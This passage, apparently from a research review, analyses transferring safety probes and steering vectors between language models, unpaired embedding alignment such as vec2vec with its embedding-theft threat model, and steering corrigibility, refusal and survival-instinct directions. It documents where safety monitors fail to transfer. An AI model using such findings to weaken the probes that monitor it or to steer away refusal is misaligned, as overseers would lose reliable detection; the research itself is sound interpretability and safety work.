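Llama-3.2-3B was the main reason for the poor results on two-option TruthfulQA. Probes transferred into it from the other five models averaged 46.4, although its own probe worked well. It was the least accurate of the six models on these questions, and a target model's accuracy was closely linked to how well probes transferred into it.

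Safety probes were the least reliable on models outside the original pool:

| Target model | Dataset | Probe trained on the target | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | BeaverTails | 95.1 | 79.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Toxic-chat | 89.6 | 87.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | BeaverTails | 85.6 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toxic-chat | 86.9 | 72.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 85.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 73.1 | 66.9 |

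The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because these models rarely gave unsafe replies to its prompts. A test set of 200 prompts would contain only about 2 to 10 unsafe replies, and the standard error for GPT-OSS was 12.6 points. The shortage of unsafe replies cannot fully explain the transferred probes' drop in performance, though, because they also did much worse on Gemma with Toxic-chat, where about a tenth of the replies were unsafe.

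Results also depended on the direction of transfer. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B scored 82.9, but one moved from Mistral to Llama scored 42.9, worse than guessing. Safety probes transferred from Mistral averaged 66.4, while those from the other five models averaged 82 to 88. Transferring within a model family helped only slightly.

AUROC understates the loss from transfer for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. When Bakker and Louizos allowed false alarms on 10% of safe replies, the anchored probes trained on the target model caught 82.0% of the unsafe replies to BeaverTails prompts, while the calibrated transferred probes caught 63.5%. For Toxic-chat, the figures were 65.9% and 53.0%. These figures also hold only if the threshold is right for the target model, which an unlabelled set of anchors does not guarantee.

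Probes usually standardize each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the source model's training data. Standardized this way, probes made from small neural networks scored only 57.7 on BeaverTails and 62.9 on Toxic-chat after transfer. Using the mean and standard deviation of the target model's own anchors instead raised the scores to 76.5 and 78.0. The change would have made no difference if the models had preserved angles exactly. Linear probes hardly benefited, partly because a shift in the inputs moves all their scores equally, which matters only when the scores are compared with a fixed threshold.

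Bakker and Louizos also looked for a way to predict failed transfers without labels. They compared the distances among the anchors in the two models, but how closely these agreed had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the AUROC of the transferred probes. Other similarity measures did no better, so there is not yet a reliable way to tell in advance whether a particular transfer will work.

### Changing the model and the data together

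To imitate the restricted-access case from the first section, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors and probe from one dataset and tested them on a different dataset and model at the same time.

For mathematics, probes trained on MATH were tested on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. On their own models, an ordinary probe scored 63.0 and an anchored probe scored 75.3. A calibrated anchored probe scored 70.5 on a different model, so it beat the ordinary probe even though both the model and the dataset had changed. On trivia, the average score was 87.0 when only the dataset changed and 86.1 when the model changed too.

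For safety, transfer again depended on direction. With a new model, probes trained on Toxic-chat scored 79.6 on BeaverTails, but those trained on BeaverTails scored 65.1 on Toxic-chat. The real conversations in Toxic-chat lay slightly further from the nearest curated BeaverTails anchor than BeaverTails examples did from the nearest Toxic-chat anchor, which suggests that the curated anchors covered the real conversations less well. In a variant of the setup, drawing half the anchors from each dataset made the two directions more equal but lowered the calibrated average from 75.0 to 70.4.

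Anchored probes also lost less performance when fine-tuning changed the model they were trained on. Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's experiment on two Qwen models by training them to refuse unsafe requests. Ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC, and anchored probes that joined six layers lost 0.1 to 4.2. The benefit may come more from joining the layers than from the anchors, since on the larger model, single-layer anchored probes mostly lost more than ordinary probes. The experiment did not test an ordinary probe on the same six joined layers.

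### Hiding which anchor is which

A transferred probe depends on each anchor being the same text in both models. To find out how well anchors can be matched from their arrangement alone, Bakker and Louizos shuffled the target's 600 safety anchors and gave a matching program only the distances between anchors within each model. The program first summarized each anchor by the spread of its distances to all the others and paired anchors across the two models that had similar summaries. It then adjusted the pairing until the two sets of distances agreed as closely as possible.

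The 20.7% recovery rate in the first section is an average of results that vary widely. For two models from the same family, the program recovered 46.8% of the matches on Toxic-chat and 20.6% on BeaverTails. For models from different families, it recovered 5.3% on Toxic-chat and 10.3% on BeaverTails, both still well above chance.

Probes worked surprisingly well with the recovered matches even though some were wrong, averaging 79.0, compared with 83.2 for the true matches and 54.8 for random ones. This may be because a wrongly matched anchor is often a similar text at a similar distance from everything else. The hardest case was again worse than the average. Toxic-chat probes moved between model families scored 68.8 with the recovered matches and 84.6 with the true ones.

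### Rebuilding a steering vector from anchors

A list of angles is enough for a probe, but steering needs a vector in the target model's own coordinates. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use anchors to construct one for a model that has contributed no labelled examples. Their 300 anchors come from 15 standard test collections. For each model, they subtract the anchors' mean activation and scale each result to length 1, which gives a matrix Â with one row per anchor. The procedure then has four steps:

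1. In each source model, compute the mean difference v for a concept from 100 labelled pairs of texts, and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute c = Â v, which lists how closely the vector points towards each anchor.
3. Average these lists over the source models.
4. In the target model, compute Âᵀc. This adds up the target's anchor vectors, each weighted by its entry in the average list.

The last step does not exactly undo the second. Even if the source and target are the same model, the result is ÂᵀÂ v, which stretches v most in the directions where the anchors vary most. Suppose two anchors point along (1, 0), two along (−1, 0), one along (0, 1) and one along (0, −1). Then ÂᵀÂ multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 2, so the vector (1, 1) becomes (4, 2), which is about 18 degrees away from its original direction. Any part of v perpendicular to all the anchors is lost, and with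 300 anchors and a width of 4,096, that part can be large.

Kim and Han tested ten concepts, including refusal, sentiment, toxicity and sycophancy, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. Across the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, the lists for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.79. Gemma's average with the other four was only 0.19, and its directions for factual questions and scientific reasoning pointed slightly the opposite way.

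Detection followed the same pattern. Probes trained on the anchor coordinates of the other models had an average AUROC of 0.95 on the four similar families and 0.74 on Gemma. A classifier for all ten concepts was 83% accurate on the four families and 16% accurate on Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing. The choice of texts may explain some of the success. The toxic examples were online comments and the non-toxic ones were news items, so a probe could score perfectly by recognizing the type of text. For sentiment and emotion, where both classes came from the same collection, the AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.77.

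Uneven stretching changes angles, which could explain Gemma's poor results. Sadeghi and Becker found signs that maps into a Gemma model stretch some directions far more than others. But they used a newer Gemma, and Bakker and Louizos's trivia probes transferred well on that model.

For steering, Kim and Han give detailed results only for Mistral, using the other four models as sources. The table shows how much each measure changed when the steering strength went from −5 to +5. JailbreakBench and XSTest are refusal tests that were not used to find the direction.

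| Measure | Rebuilt vector | Mistral's own mean difference | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, original test | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

The rebuilt vector had 71–98% of the effect of Mistral's own vector on refusal, but less than half on sentiment and emotion. At full positive strength, it raised refusal on JailbreakBench to 65%, compared with 54% for Mistral's own vector. But the refusal figures count every reply that Llama Guard judged safe as a refusal, including harmless but irrelevant answers. Neither vector had a consistent effect on gender or racial bias.

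Side effects make the comparison less certain. At a strength of 5 in either direction, even a random vector cut Mistral's accuracy on math problems from 64% to about 15%. Kim and Han compared the vectors at equal strength, whereas Sadeghi and Becker compared them at equal side effects.

Choosing the layers is also an exception to the claim that the target needs no labelled data. Kim and Han chose the layers that maximized agreement between the models' concept directions, and finding those directions requires labelled texts for every model, including the target. This hardly matters for detection, since always using the layer five-eighths of the way through each model worked just as well. They did not repeat the steering test with a fixed rule.

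## Translating between representation spaces without paired examples

Learned maps and anchors require texts that both models have processed. Researchers can sometimes align two spaces without such texts, using only the way each model arranges its own activations. They have developed this approach mainly for sentence encoders, which turn a whole text into a single vector called an *embedding*, and much less for the layer activations of generative models.

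### How distances can identify a match

Suppose model A's activations form three clusters, for texts about football, tennis and tax law. The similarity is 0.9 between football and tennis, 0.3 between football and tax law, and 0.1 between tennis and tax law. Model B's activations form clusters P, Q and R, whose topics we don't know. The similarity is 0.9 between P and R, 0.3 between Q and R, and 0.1 between P and Q. If both models arrange topics in the same way, R must be football, because it is the only cluster with similarities of both 0.9 and 0.3. That makes P tennis and Q tax law. But if the two sports were equally similar to tax law, we could not tell which of P and R was football.

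Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*. They assume that neither model gives two different data points the same representation, and that the two models agree on the distance between any two points. The distances and the density of the data then determine the alignment if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning no way of moving the points that preserves both the distances and the density. Exact symmetry is rare, since an arbitrarily small change in the density can remove it, but a slight asymmetry may be hard to detect in a finite sample. Syrota and colleagues also point out that common training methods for encoders push embeddings towards an even spread over a sphere, which is unchanged by any rotation.

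These assumptions are demanding for a weak model, which may give a valid proof and a flawed one nearly the same activation.

### Unsupervised word translation

The idea comes from work on translating words, as Dar recounts in *mini-vec2vec* (2025). In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues noticed that word vectors from different languages had similar geometry, and used a small dictionary to fit a linear map between them. In 2017, Conneau and colleagues, among others, removed the need for a dictionary through *adversarial training*. A network called a discriminator learns to distinguish translated word vectors from real ones in the other language, while the map learns to make the two hard to distinguish.

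In 2018, several groups replaced the discriminator with a direct search for matching words. Artetxe and colleagues compared how each word's similarities to all other words were distributed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used *optimal transport*, which here looks for the matching that best preserves the distances between words. Words are easier to match than sentences because vocabularies are limited and most words have a counterpart in the other language, while two collections of sentences may contain no translations of each other's sentences.

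### How vec2vec works

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) extended unpaired translation from words to whole texts. In its threat model, an attacker steals a database of embeddings without the texts or the encoder that produced them. The attacker can run a different encoder on other texts, and wants to translate the stolen embeddings into that encoder's space. The paper's method, vec2vec, relies on a stronger form of the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which such a translation can be learned without any pairs.

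An input adapter for each encoder, A₁ or A₂, converts its embeddings into a shared *latent space*. A common network T processes the result, and an output adapter, B₁ or B₂, converts it into an embedding for one of the encoders. For an embedding x from encoder 1 and y from encoder 2, the translations are

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))),

F₂(y) = B₁(T(A₂(y))).

All the components are small nonlinear neural networks. Jha and colleagues train them together with four losses:

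- The *adversarial loss* uses discriminators to make translated embeddings look like real ones from the target encoder. Other discriminators make the latent vectors from the two encoders look alike. The collections can match as a whole even if the translation sends football texts to where tax law belongs and vice versa.
- The *reconstruction loss*, |B₁(T(A₁(x))) − x|² and its equivalent for y, penalizes adapters that lose information on the way into the latent space and back to the same encoder.
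- The *cycle-consistency loss*, |F₂(F₁(x)) − x|² and its equivalent for y, requires a translation there and back to return the original embedding. This keeps different texts distinct, but F₂ could simply undo a swap made by F₁.
- The *vector space preservation loss* is meant to keep the similarities between texts the same after translation. It penalizes the swap of football and tax law unless the two topics have the same similarities to everything else.

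In one test, removing the cycle-consistency loss, the vector space preservation loss or the latent discriminators lowered the share of correct matches from 91% to 0%, as did not tuning the training settings. Jha and colleagues apparently trained each variant fully only once, so some may have failed by chance.

### Tests on text encoders

The main experiments used five encoders with 109 to 278 million parameters: GTR, GTE, E5, Stella and Granite. Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. For each test text, they translated its embedding and ranked 8,192 real target embeddings by cosine similarity to the translation. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often the correct embedding ranked first. The correct embedding's mean rank is 1 for a perfect translator and about 4,096 for a random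 one.

"Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings" compares vec2vec with two baselines. The naive baseline leaves the embedding unchanged. The optimal-transport baseline has an easier task than vec2vec because it receives both encoders' embeddings of the same texts and only has to match them.

| Translation | vec2vec cosine | vec2vec top-1 | vec2vec mean rank | Naive mean rank | Transport cosine | Transport mean rank |
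|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTE | 0.87 | 95% | 1.18 | 4,089 | 0.85 | 2,680 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 2.88 | 4,083 | 0.83 | 3,888 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 2.56 | 4,081 | 0.70 | 3,877 |
| Stella to GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GTE to E5 | 0.87 | 99% | 5.19 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| CLIP to Granite | 0.74 | 72% | 4.46 | – | 0.69 | 4,053 |
| GTR to CLIP | 0.73 | 13% | 711 | – | 0.59 | 4,097 |
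| GTE to CLIP | 0.62 | 0% | 3,233 | – | 0.76 | 4,027 |

GTE, E5 and Stella are all built on BERT, and their embeddings can be matched without any translation, so the 14 translations between encoders with different base models are more informative. In those, vec2vec had a top-1 accuracy of 82–100%, while both baselines found almost no correct matches. Translation to and from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, was much less reliable.

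The cosine similarities overstate how well the translations work. Optimal transport from Granite to GTE reached a cosine similarity of 0.85 without matching embeddings to the right texts. One reason is that all embeddings from the same encoder share a large component, which Dar estimates at roughly 30–70% of their length, so a translation can score well by getting that component right.

The same problem appeared when Jha and colleagues changed the data. Top-1 accuracy for translation between encoders with different base models was 53–100% among 800 candidates on tweets, but only 1–60% among 8,192 candidates on hospital records. For translation from Granite to GTE, accuracy fell from 95% on Natural Questions to 8% on the hospital records, while cosine similarity fell only from 0.87 to 0.85.

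One experiment used vec2vec to translate between GTE and a Qwen embedding model with 4 billion parameters, about 37 times as many as GTE. Vec2vec found the correct match among 1,024 candidates 92% of the time from GTE to Qwen and 88% in the other direction. A large difference in size is therefore not always an obstacle, although training this translator took 20 days on an A100 GPU.

Training was also unstable. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs for their main results. When they trained 15 translators for a pair of encoders with the same base model, 14 reached 80% top-1 accuracy within ten passes through the data, but only 3 of 15 did so for a pair with different base models.

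### A linear alternative

Dar's mini-vec2vec removes the adversarial training and replaces the neural networks with a single matrix. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean from each encoder's embeddings and scale every embedding to length 1.
2. Divide each collection into 20 clusters and compute the similarities between cluster centres within each space, S_A and S_B. Then search for the matching π that maximizes Σ S_A(i, j) S_B(π(i), π(j)), as in the football example.
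3. Repeat the second step 30 times with new clusters. Describe each text by its similarities to all 600 centres. This is the anchor method, with matched cluster centres instead of shared texts.
4. Pair each text in A with the average of the 50 texts in B that have the most similar descriptions.
5. Fit an orthogonal matrix W to these artificial pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). If the singular value decomposition of Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ is UDVᵀ, the best choice is W = UVᵀ.
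6. Map a sample of A's embeddings with W, pair each with the average of its 50 nearest embeddings in B, and refit W. Repeat this up to 100 times, averaging each new matrix with the old one.
7. Refit W once more using the centres of 500 larger-scale groups instead of individual texts.

Twenty clusters can be matched in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so the search in the second step may not find the best matching. The 30 repetitions reduce the effect of a wrong matching, which adds only some noise to the descriptions.

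The procedure took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec, and used about 26,000 embeddings from each encoder instead of a million. On all 20 translations between the five text encoders, top-1 accuracy was 96–100% and the mean rank was at most 1.10. The two hardest translations for vec2vec, GTR to E5 and E5 to GTR, improved to 98% and 96%. The method often found a poor solution for GTR and GTE, so Dar used 30 clusters for that pair. Someone without paired texts might not notice that a solution was poor.

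These results suggest that the map between the encoders is close to a rotation once the embeddings are centred and scaled. For a rotation, the probe rule and the steering rule give the same result, so W could transfer a concept direction for use as either a probe or a steering vector.

### Replications and extensions

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, re-ran both methods on ten translations between the same five encoders. They averaged over all runs, because without pairs there is no accuracy score for choosing the best one. Vec2vec was at or near chance on five of the ten, and its best mean rank was 1,143 out of 8,192. They trained it on 250,000 passages per encoder, a quarter of the original number, which may explain part of the difference. Mini-vec2vec had a mean rank below 2 on nine translations and 20.6 on GTR to GTE, a pair Dar had also had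 trouble with.

Schnaus and colleagues then improved the linear method with a better search for matching clusters and a simpler refinement step. Their version, GeoWarP, had a mean rank of at most 2.2 on each of the ten translations. The better search mattered most. Standard optimal-transport searches on individual texts performed near chance for GTR and GTE, although the same embeddings contained enough information for an almost perfect match.

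Image encoders have also been aligned with language models using separate sets of images and captions. This unpaired alignment recovered broad categories but few details. On average, 15% of the wrong candidates were closer to the translated embedding than the right one was, compared with 22% for mini-vec2vec and 50% by chance. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, the figure was 0.06%.

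Schnaus and colleagues included a generative language model, Qwen3-8B, in this experiment. They prompted it to imagine the scene in each caption and averaged its hidden states over the generated text. After aligning these averages with an image encoder, they assigned each image to one of ten classes by finding the nearest class description in Qwen's space. This classified 79.6% of the images correctly. However, none of the methods reliably aligned Qwen's hidden states when the captions were long and detailed.

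*Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026) used a rotation fitted without pairs to join the lower layers of one image classifier to the upper layers of another. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the hybrid was 72.8% accurate, compared with 73.5% when the rotation was fitted on pairs. With 100 classes, the accuracies were 31.2% and 34.5%. The two classifiers had the same architecture and apparently processed the same 1,024 images, with only the matching between their representations hidden. For more complex spaces, including CLIP embeddings and word vectors, the method often still needed some pairs.

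Narayanaswamy and colleagues restarted their search 50 times and kept the rotation that made the two sets of points overlap most. High overlap usually meant a good alignment. Predicting whether two spaces can be aligned at all is harder. In experiments by Schnaus and colleagues, CKA explained 69% of the variation in success across 14 pairs of data types, but computing CKA requires paired examples.

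*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) extends unpaired alignment to brain scans. It uses one rotation per person to map responses to images into a common space, where the closest match to one person's response was another person's response to the same image 82% of the time.

### Whether concept directions need unpaired alignment

No one appears to have published a transfer of a probe or steering vector between generative language models that were aligned on entirely separate texts. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on paired activations, as did Sadeghi and Becker. The hidden-anchor test by Bakker and Louizos came closer, but both models had processed the same anchors.

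In the nearest equivalent with vec2vec, Jha and colleagues inferred the topics of translated embeddings. They embedded each topic's name with the target encoder and chose the name closest to the translated embedding, so the name's embedding acted as a probe that needed no labelled examples. Translation preserved broad topics much better than specialized ones. Between encoders with different base models, this method gave a correct topic for 24–37% of tweets, about the same as when one encoder embedded both the tweets and the names. For hospital records, a correct disease description was among the top ten out of 2,673 in only 9–36% of cases, compared with 76–100% when one encoder embedded both the records and the descriptions.

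For most uses, paired activations are easy to get, because anyone who can run both models can give them the same texts. In one image-caption experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, most paired methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's result without any. Running a few hundred texts through two models takes far less effort than checking whether an unpaired alignment has worked.

Steering requires running the target model, so paired activations can be collected by running the same texts through both models, unless the source model is inaccessible. A probe needs only recorded activations. Unpaired alignment could therefore help someone who has a log of activations but not the private texts behind them, or whose source model is no longer available. Restricted access alone does not create this need. For example, in the case Bakker and Louizos considered, the owner of a private model can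 still run public reference texts through it.

Unpaired alignment is more useful as evidence that models share structure. A paired map can stretch one space to fit another, whereas unpaired methods succeed only if the distances in the two spaces are already similar. Most of the evidence so far comes from encoders that learned to place similar texts close together on a sphere. Syrota and colleagues consider it an open question whether the results extend to models trained in other ways. Generative models may be harder to align if the maps between them stretch directions unevenly, as seems to happen with Gemma.

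Matching texts is also an easier test than preserving a particular concept. When mapping Granite embeddings to GTR's space, mini-vec2vec found the right text 99% of the time, but the average cosine between the mapped and real embeddings was only 0.57 after centring. Even with the best rescaling, a mapped vector with that cosine accounts for only about a third of the real vector's squared length. That is enough to identify a text among thousands, mostly by its subject, but it may not capture whether the text is true, since a statement and its negation have the same subject.

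## Steering a larger model with vectors found in a smaller one

A steering vector found in a small model can change the behaviour of a much larger one, in one case a model with more than a hundred times as many parameters. How strongly such a result suggests that the models share concepts depends mainly on the data used to fit the map between them. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, fitted maps on the same labelled texts that defined each concept. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. Bello and colleagues used general text, as did Chen and colleagues. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used texts that both models had processed. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025),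 in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used only the models' output matrices and no texts.

| Experiment | Map fitted on | Models | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The concept's own texts, or another concept's | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B in all directions; Qwen2 0.5B to 7B | Choice between two answers; scores of written answers |
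| Oozeer and colleagues | The concept's own texts | Smaller to larger Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | Removal of backdoors |
| Bello and colleagues | 10 million tokens of general text | Gemma 2 2B to 9B | Agreement with the target's own vector |
| Chen and colleagues | Web text | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, both directions | Language of the response |
| Lee and colleagues | Output vectors of 100,000 tokens | Llama 3 1B and 3B to 8B, and other pairs | Choice between two answers |
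| Vitenko | Texts that both models processed | Qwen3 1.7B to 8B, 30B and 235B | Length of reasoning, accuracy |

### Maps fitted on the concept's own texts

Huang and colleagues tested eleven concepts. For seven of them, including corrigibility, sycophancy and survival instinct, they computed the vectors as mean differences from the paired answers of Panickssery and colleagues. They transferred each vector between three chat models and measured the probability of the answer that shows the concept on 50 new questions. Averaged over concepts and models, the transferred vectors raised this probability by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for the target model's own vectors.

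Such close agreement would appear even if the two models had nothing in common. Let sᵢ and tᵢ be the source's and target's activations on text i. With fewer texts than source dimensions, the sᵢ are normally linearly independent, so least squares finds a matrix M that fits every text exactly:

M sᵢ = tᵢ.

The source's mean difference is a weighted sum of the same activations, v_S = Σ cᵢ sᵢ, where cᵢ is 1/n₊ for each of the n₊ texts with the concept and −1/n₋ for each of the n₋ texts without it. Therefore

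M v_S = Σ cᵢ M sᵢ = Σ cᵢ tᵢ = v_T,

which is the target's own mean difference. Adding an offset to the map would change nothing, because the weights sum to zero.

A fitted map can produce the target's mean difference even when the source's activations encode nothing about the texts. Suppose a source assigns the activation (1, 0, 0) to a positive text and (0, 1, 0) to a negative one, based only on their order in a file. The target's activations for the same texts are (3, 1) and (0, 2). The fitted map sends (1, 0, 0) to (3, 1) and (0, 1, 0) to (0, 2), so it sends the source's mean difference, (1, −1, 0), to (3, −1), which is the target's mean difference.

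The datasets of Huang and colleagues were small enough for this to happen. The seven concepts had between 290 and 1,000 examples each. Even if each example counts as two texts, the largest set had 2,000 texts, fewer than the three models' widths of 3,584 or 4,096. The results also look like repeated measurements of a single vector. Across the 42 combinations of concept, source and target, the results of the transferred vector and the target's own vector differed by 0.4 points on average and 2.1 at most. Huang and colleagues report that transferred vectors did best in 31 of 42 comparisons. But each comparison apparently included two transferred vectors and only one of the target's own, so a transferred vector would do best in about 28 by chance alone.

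For the other four concepts (happiness, fear, fairness and harmfulness), the steering vector was the first principal component of the differences between the source's activations on paired, labelled texts, which is the direction along which those differences vary most. This component is a weighted sum of the differences, so an exact map turns it into a weighted sum of the target's own differences on the same texts. The weights still come from the source, so the result may not equal the target's own first principal component.

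With more texts than source dimensions, the map can no longer fit every text exactly. M v_S still equals v_T if some linear function of the source's activations reproduces the weights cᵢ, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every linear function of those activations. In that case, a successful transfer shows that the source separates the two classes. The transfer still saves no work, because anyone who can run the target on the labelled texts can compute the target's mean difference directly.

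Huang, Bello, Oozeer, Lee and their colleagues all report that transferred vectors can change a target model's behaviour on refusal and harmful output, in several cases about as much as the target's own vectors do. Harmfulness was also the main concept when Huang and colleagues tested transfer from a smaller model, Qwen2 0.5B, to a larger one, Qwen2 7B. They again fitted the map on the concept's own texts, using at most 256 of them for a source model with a width of 896. The test therefore cannot separate the small model's contribution from what the map copied from the large one.

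### Maps fitted on another concept's texts

Huang and colleagues also transferred each vector using a map fitted on texts for a different concept. This test is more informative because the derivation does not apply to it. The table shows the average increase in score over no steering, calculated from their results for individual models. GPT-4o mini assigned the scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Target's own vector | Map from the concept's texts | Map from another concept's texts |
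|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the concept's answer, seven concepts (points) | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| Score of written answers, same seven concepts | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Happiness score | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Fear score | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The vectors kept about 86% of their effect on two-option questions, about half on written answers, and very little on fear. Huang and colleagues count 17 failures in 216 cases, but they list only 108 results for these maps, and 22 of those are worse than with no steering. Part of the drop for fear may come from the steering strengths, which the researchers chose by hand and set lower for most of these maps.

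The result on two-option questions is evidence of transfer, but only for vectors defined on texts similar to those used to fit the map. Huang and colleagues apparently paired the seven concepts with each other, so both sets of texts had the same format. Several of the concepts also overlap in subject, since corrigibility, survival instinct and coordination with other AI systems all concern an AI's attitude to human control. A map could therefore do well by aligning only the directions that such questions have in common.

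Huang and colleagues instead suggest that different concepts lead to nearly the same map. They compared the maps with a measure designed for images and found similarities of 0.87 to 0.95, against 0.05 to 0.13 for random matrices. Their other figures do not fit this explanation. If the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, a random matrix for Llama 2 to Qwen2 whose entries have variance 1 has a size of about 3,831. The reported distance from the random matrix to the fitted maps averages 3,855. Since a random matrix is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, the fitted maps must have a size of about √(3,855² − 3,831²), or 430. The average distance between the fitted maps was 574, so they were nearly as far apart as two unrelated maps of that size, which would be about 610 apart. The figures for Llama 3.1 to Llama 2 show a similar result.

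This is expected with so few texts, because the pseudo-inverse that Huang and colleagues used gives zero for any direction perpendicular to all the source activations in the fitting texts. Maps fitted on different texts therefore cover different parts of the source's space, and each map transfers only the component of a vector that lies in the part it covers.

### Random vectors and equal strength

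Adding a large enough vector in any direction disrupts a language model, so an effect counts as transfer only if a random vector of the same strength does not produce it. When Huang and colleagues replaced the fitted map with a random matrix, steering failed. Most probabilities ended up near 50%, wherever they had started, as one would expect if the model were so badly disrupted that it chose between the two answers at random.

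The vectors produced by the random maps were probably far too strong. The reported distances match random matrices whose entries have variance 1, and multiplying a vector by such a matrix with 4,096 rows makes it about √4,096 = 64 times longer. Huang and colleagues describe no correction for this. On questions about coordination with other AI systems, Qwen2's own vector raised the probability of the relevant answer from 9% to 11%, while vectors from the random maps raised it to about 50%, so by this measure alone the random vectors steered better. Vectors copied between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 in either direction without a map also brought most probabilities close to 50%, which again gives little evidence of whether the direction was wrong or the vector too strong.

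### Maps fitted on general text

A map fitted on general text avoids the circularity, because the fitting data do not include the target's activations on the labelled examples. Bello and colleagues fitted such maps from Gemma 2 2B to 9B on The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. For the chat versions, they replaced a third of that text with real conversations. They recommend pairing layers at similar relative depths, but the maps they list connect layer 20 of 26 in the smaller model to layer 20 of 42 in the larger.

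They tested the vectors on 13 sets of two-option questions about a model's attitudes and self-image. For each question, they steered the 9B model once with its own vector and once with the vector from the 2B model, and each time took the difference between the two answers' scores. They then correlated the two sets of differences across questions at each steering strength. The average correlation ranged from 0.73, for preferring short-term rewards, to 0.98, for believing that no humans are watching.

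These correlations are difficult to interpret, because a vector with no effect can produce a high correlation. Suppose three questions have differences of 5, 0 and −5 without steering, and the target's own vector raises each by 1, to 6, 1 and −4. A transferred vector that does nothing leaves them at 5, 0 and −5, and the correlation is still 1. Bello and colleagues also report small squared errors between the two sets, from 0.005 to 0.096, but do not compare these errors with the size of the steering effect or with the errors of a random vector. The tests therefore do not show what share of the effect transferred.

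Their experiment with generated text is easier to judge, though it is small. They took features for capital letters, dogs and French from the 2B model's sparse autoencoder. With the transferred dog feature, the 9B model continued a passage that did not mention dogs by writing a story about a dog-catcher and fleas. Steering worked better with a map fitted directly from the autoencoder's feature strengths to the larger model's activations than with a map from the smaller model's activations. They attribute this to information lost when recovering the feature strengths from an activation.

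Chen and colleagues tested whether steering could make a Gemma model answer English prompts in another language, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. For each of 20 European languages, they computed a vector as the mean activation on text in that language minus the mean on English translations of it. They then steered the model on 163 prompts, none of which asked for another language, and counted the responses in the intended language. To steer, they set each activation's component along the vector to its average for text in the intended language, rather than adding a fixed multiple of the vector. Without steering, each of the 20 languages accounted for at most 1% of responses. The table gives percentages for some of them.

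| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Danish | 42 | 25 | 65 | 14 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The German vector worked almost as well after transfer in either direction between the models, while the Czech vector was useless after transfer. The Greek results are the clearest evidence that the map can lose a direction that both models have. Each model's own vector produced Greek in at least 85% of responses, but the vector transferred from the 2B model produced it in only 4% of the 9B model's responses.

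Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text, which they used to fit the map. This is consistent with the explanation suggested for semantic features, that minimizing squared error does little to preserve features that are rare in the fitting data. Adding more Greek and Czech text to that data would test this explanation.

The 9B model's own result in the French row is suspiciously low, so the much higher score of the vector from the 2B model may not be a success for transfer. The 9B model's own vectors scored 9% or less on all nine languages from French to Romanian, in alphabetical order of language code, while the 2B model's own vectors scored between 23% and 83% on them. A fault in that part of the experiment is more likely than a property common to French, Hungarian and Latvian. For the eleven remaining languages, the 9B model's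 own vectors produced the right language in 54% of responses on average, and the transferred vectors did so in 18%. For transfer from the 9B model to the 2B model, the averages across all 20 languages were 54% with the 2B model's own vectors and 29% with the transferred ones.

### Maps fitted on output embeddings

Lee and colleagues fitted a matrix that maps between two models' vectors without running either model on any text. Models in one family share a vocabulary, so each token provides a pair of vectors, one row from each model's output matrix. Lee and colleagues fitted the map to 100,000 such pairs by least squares and applied it to steering vectors from middle layers.

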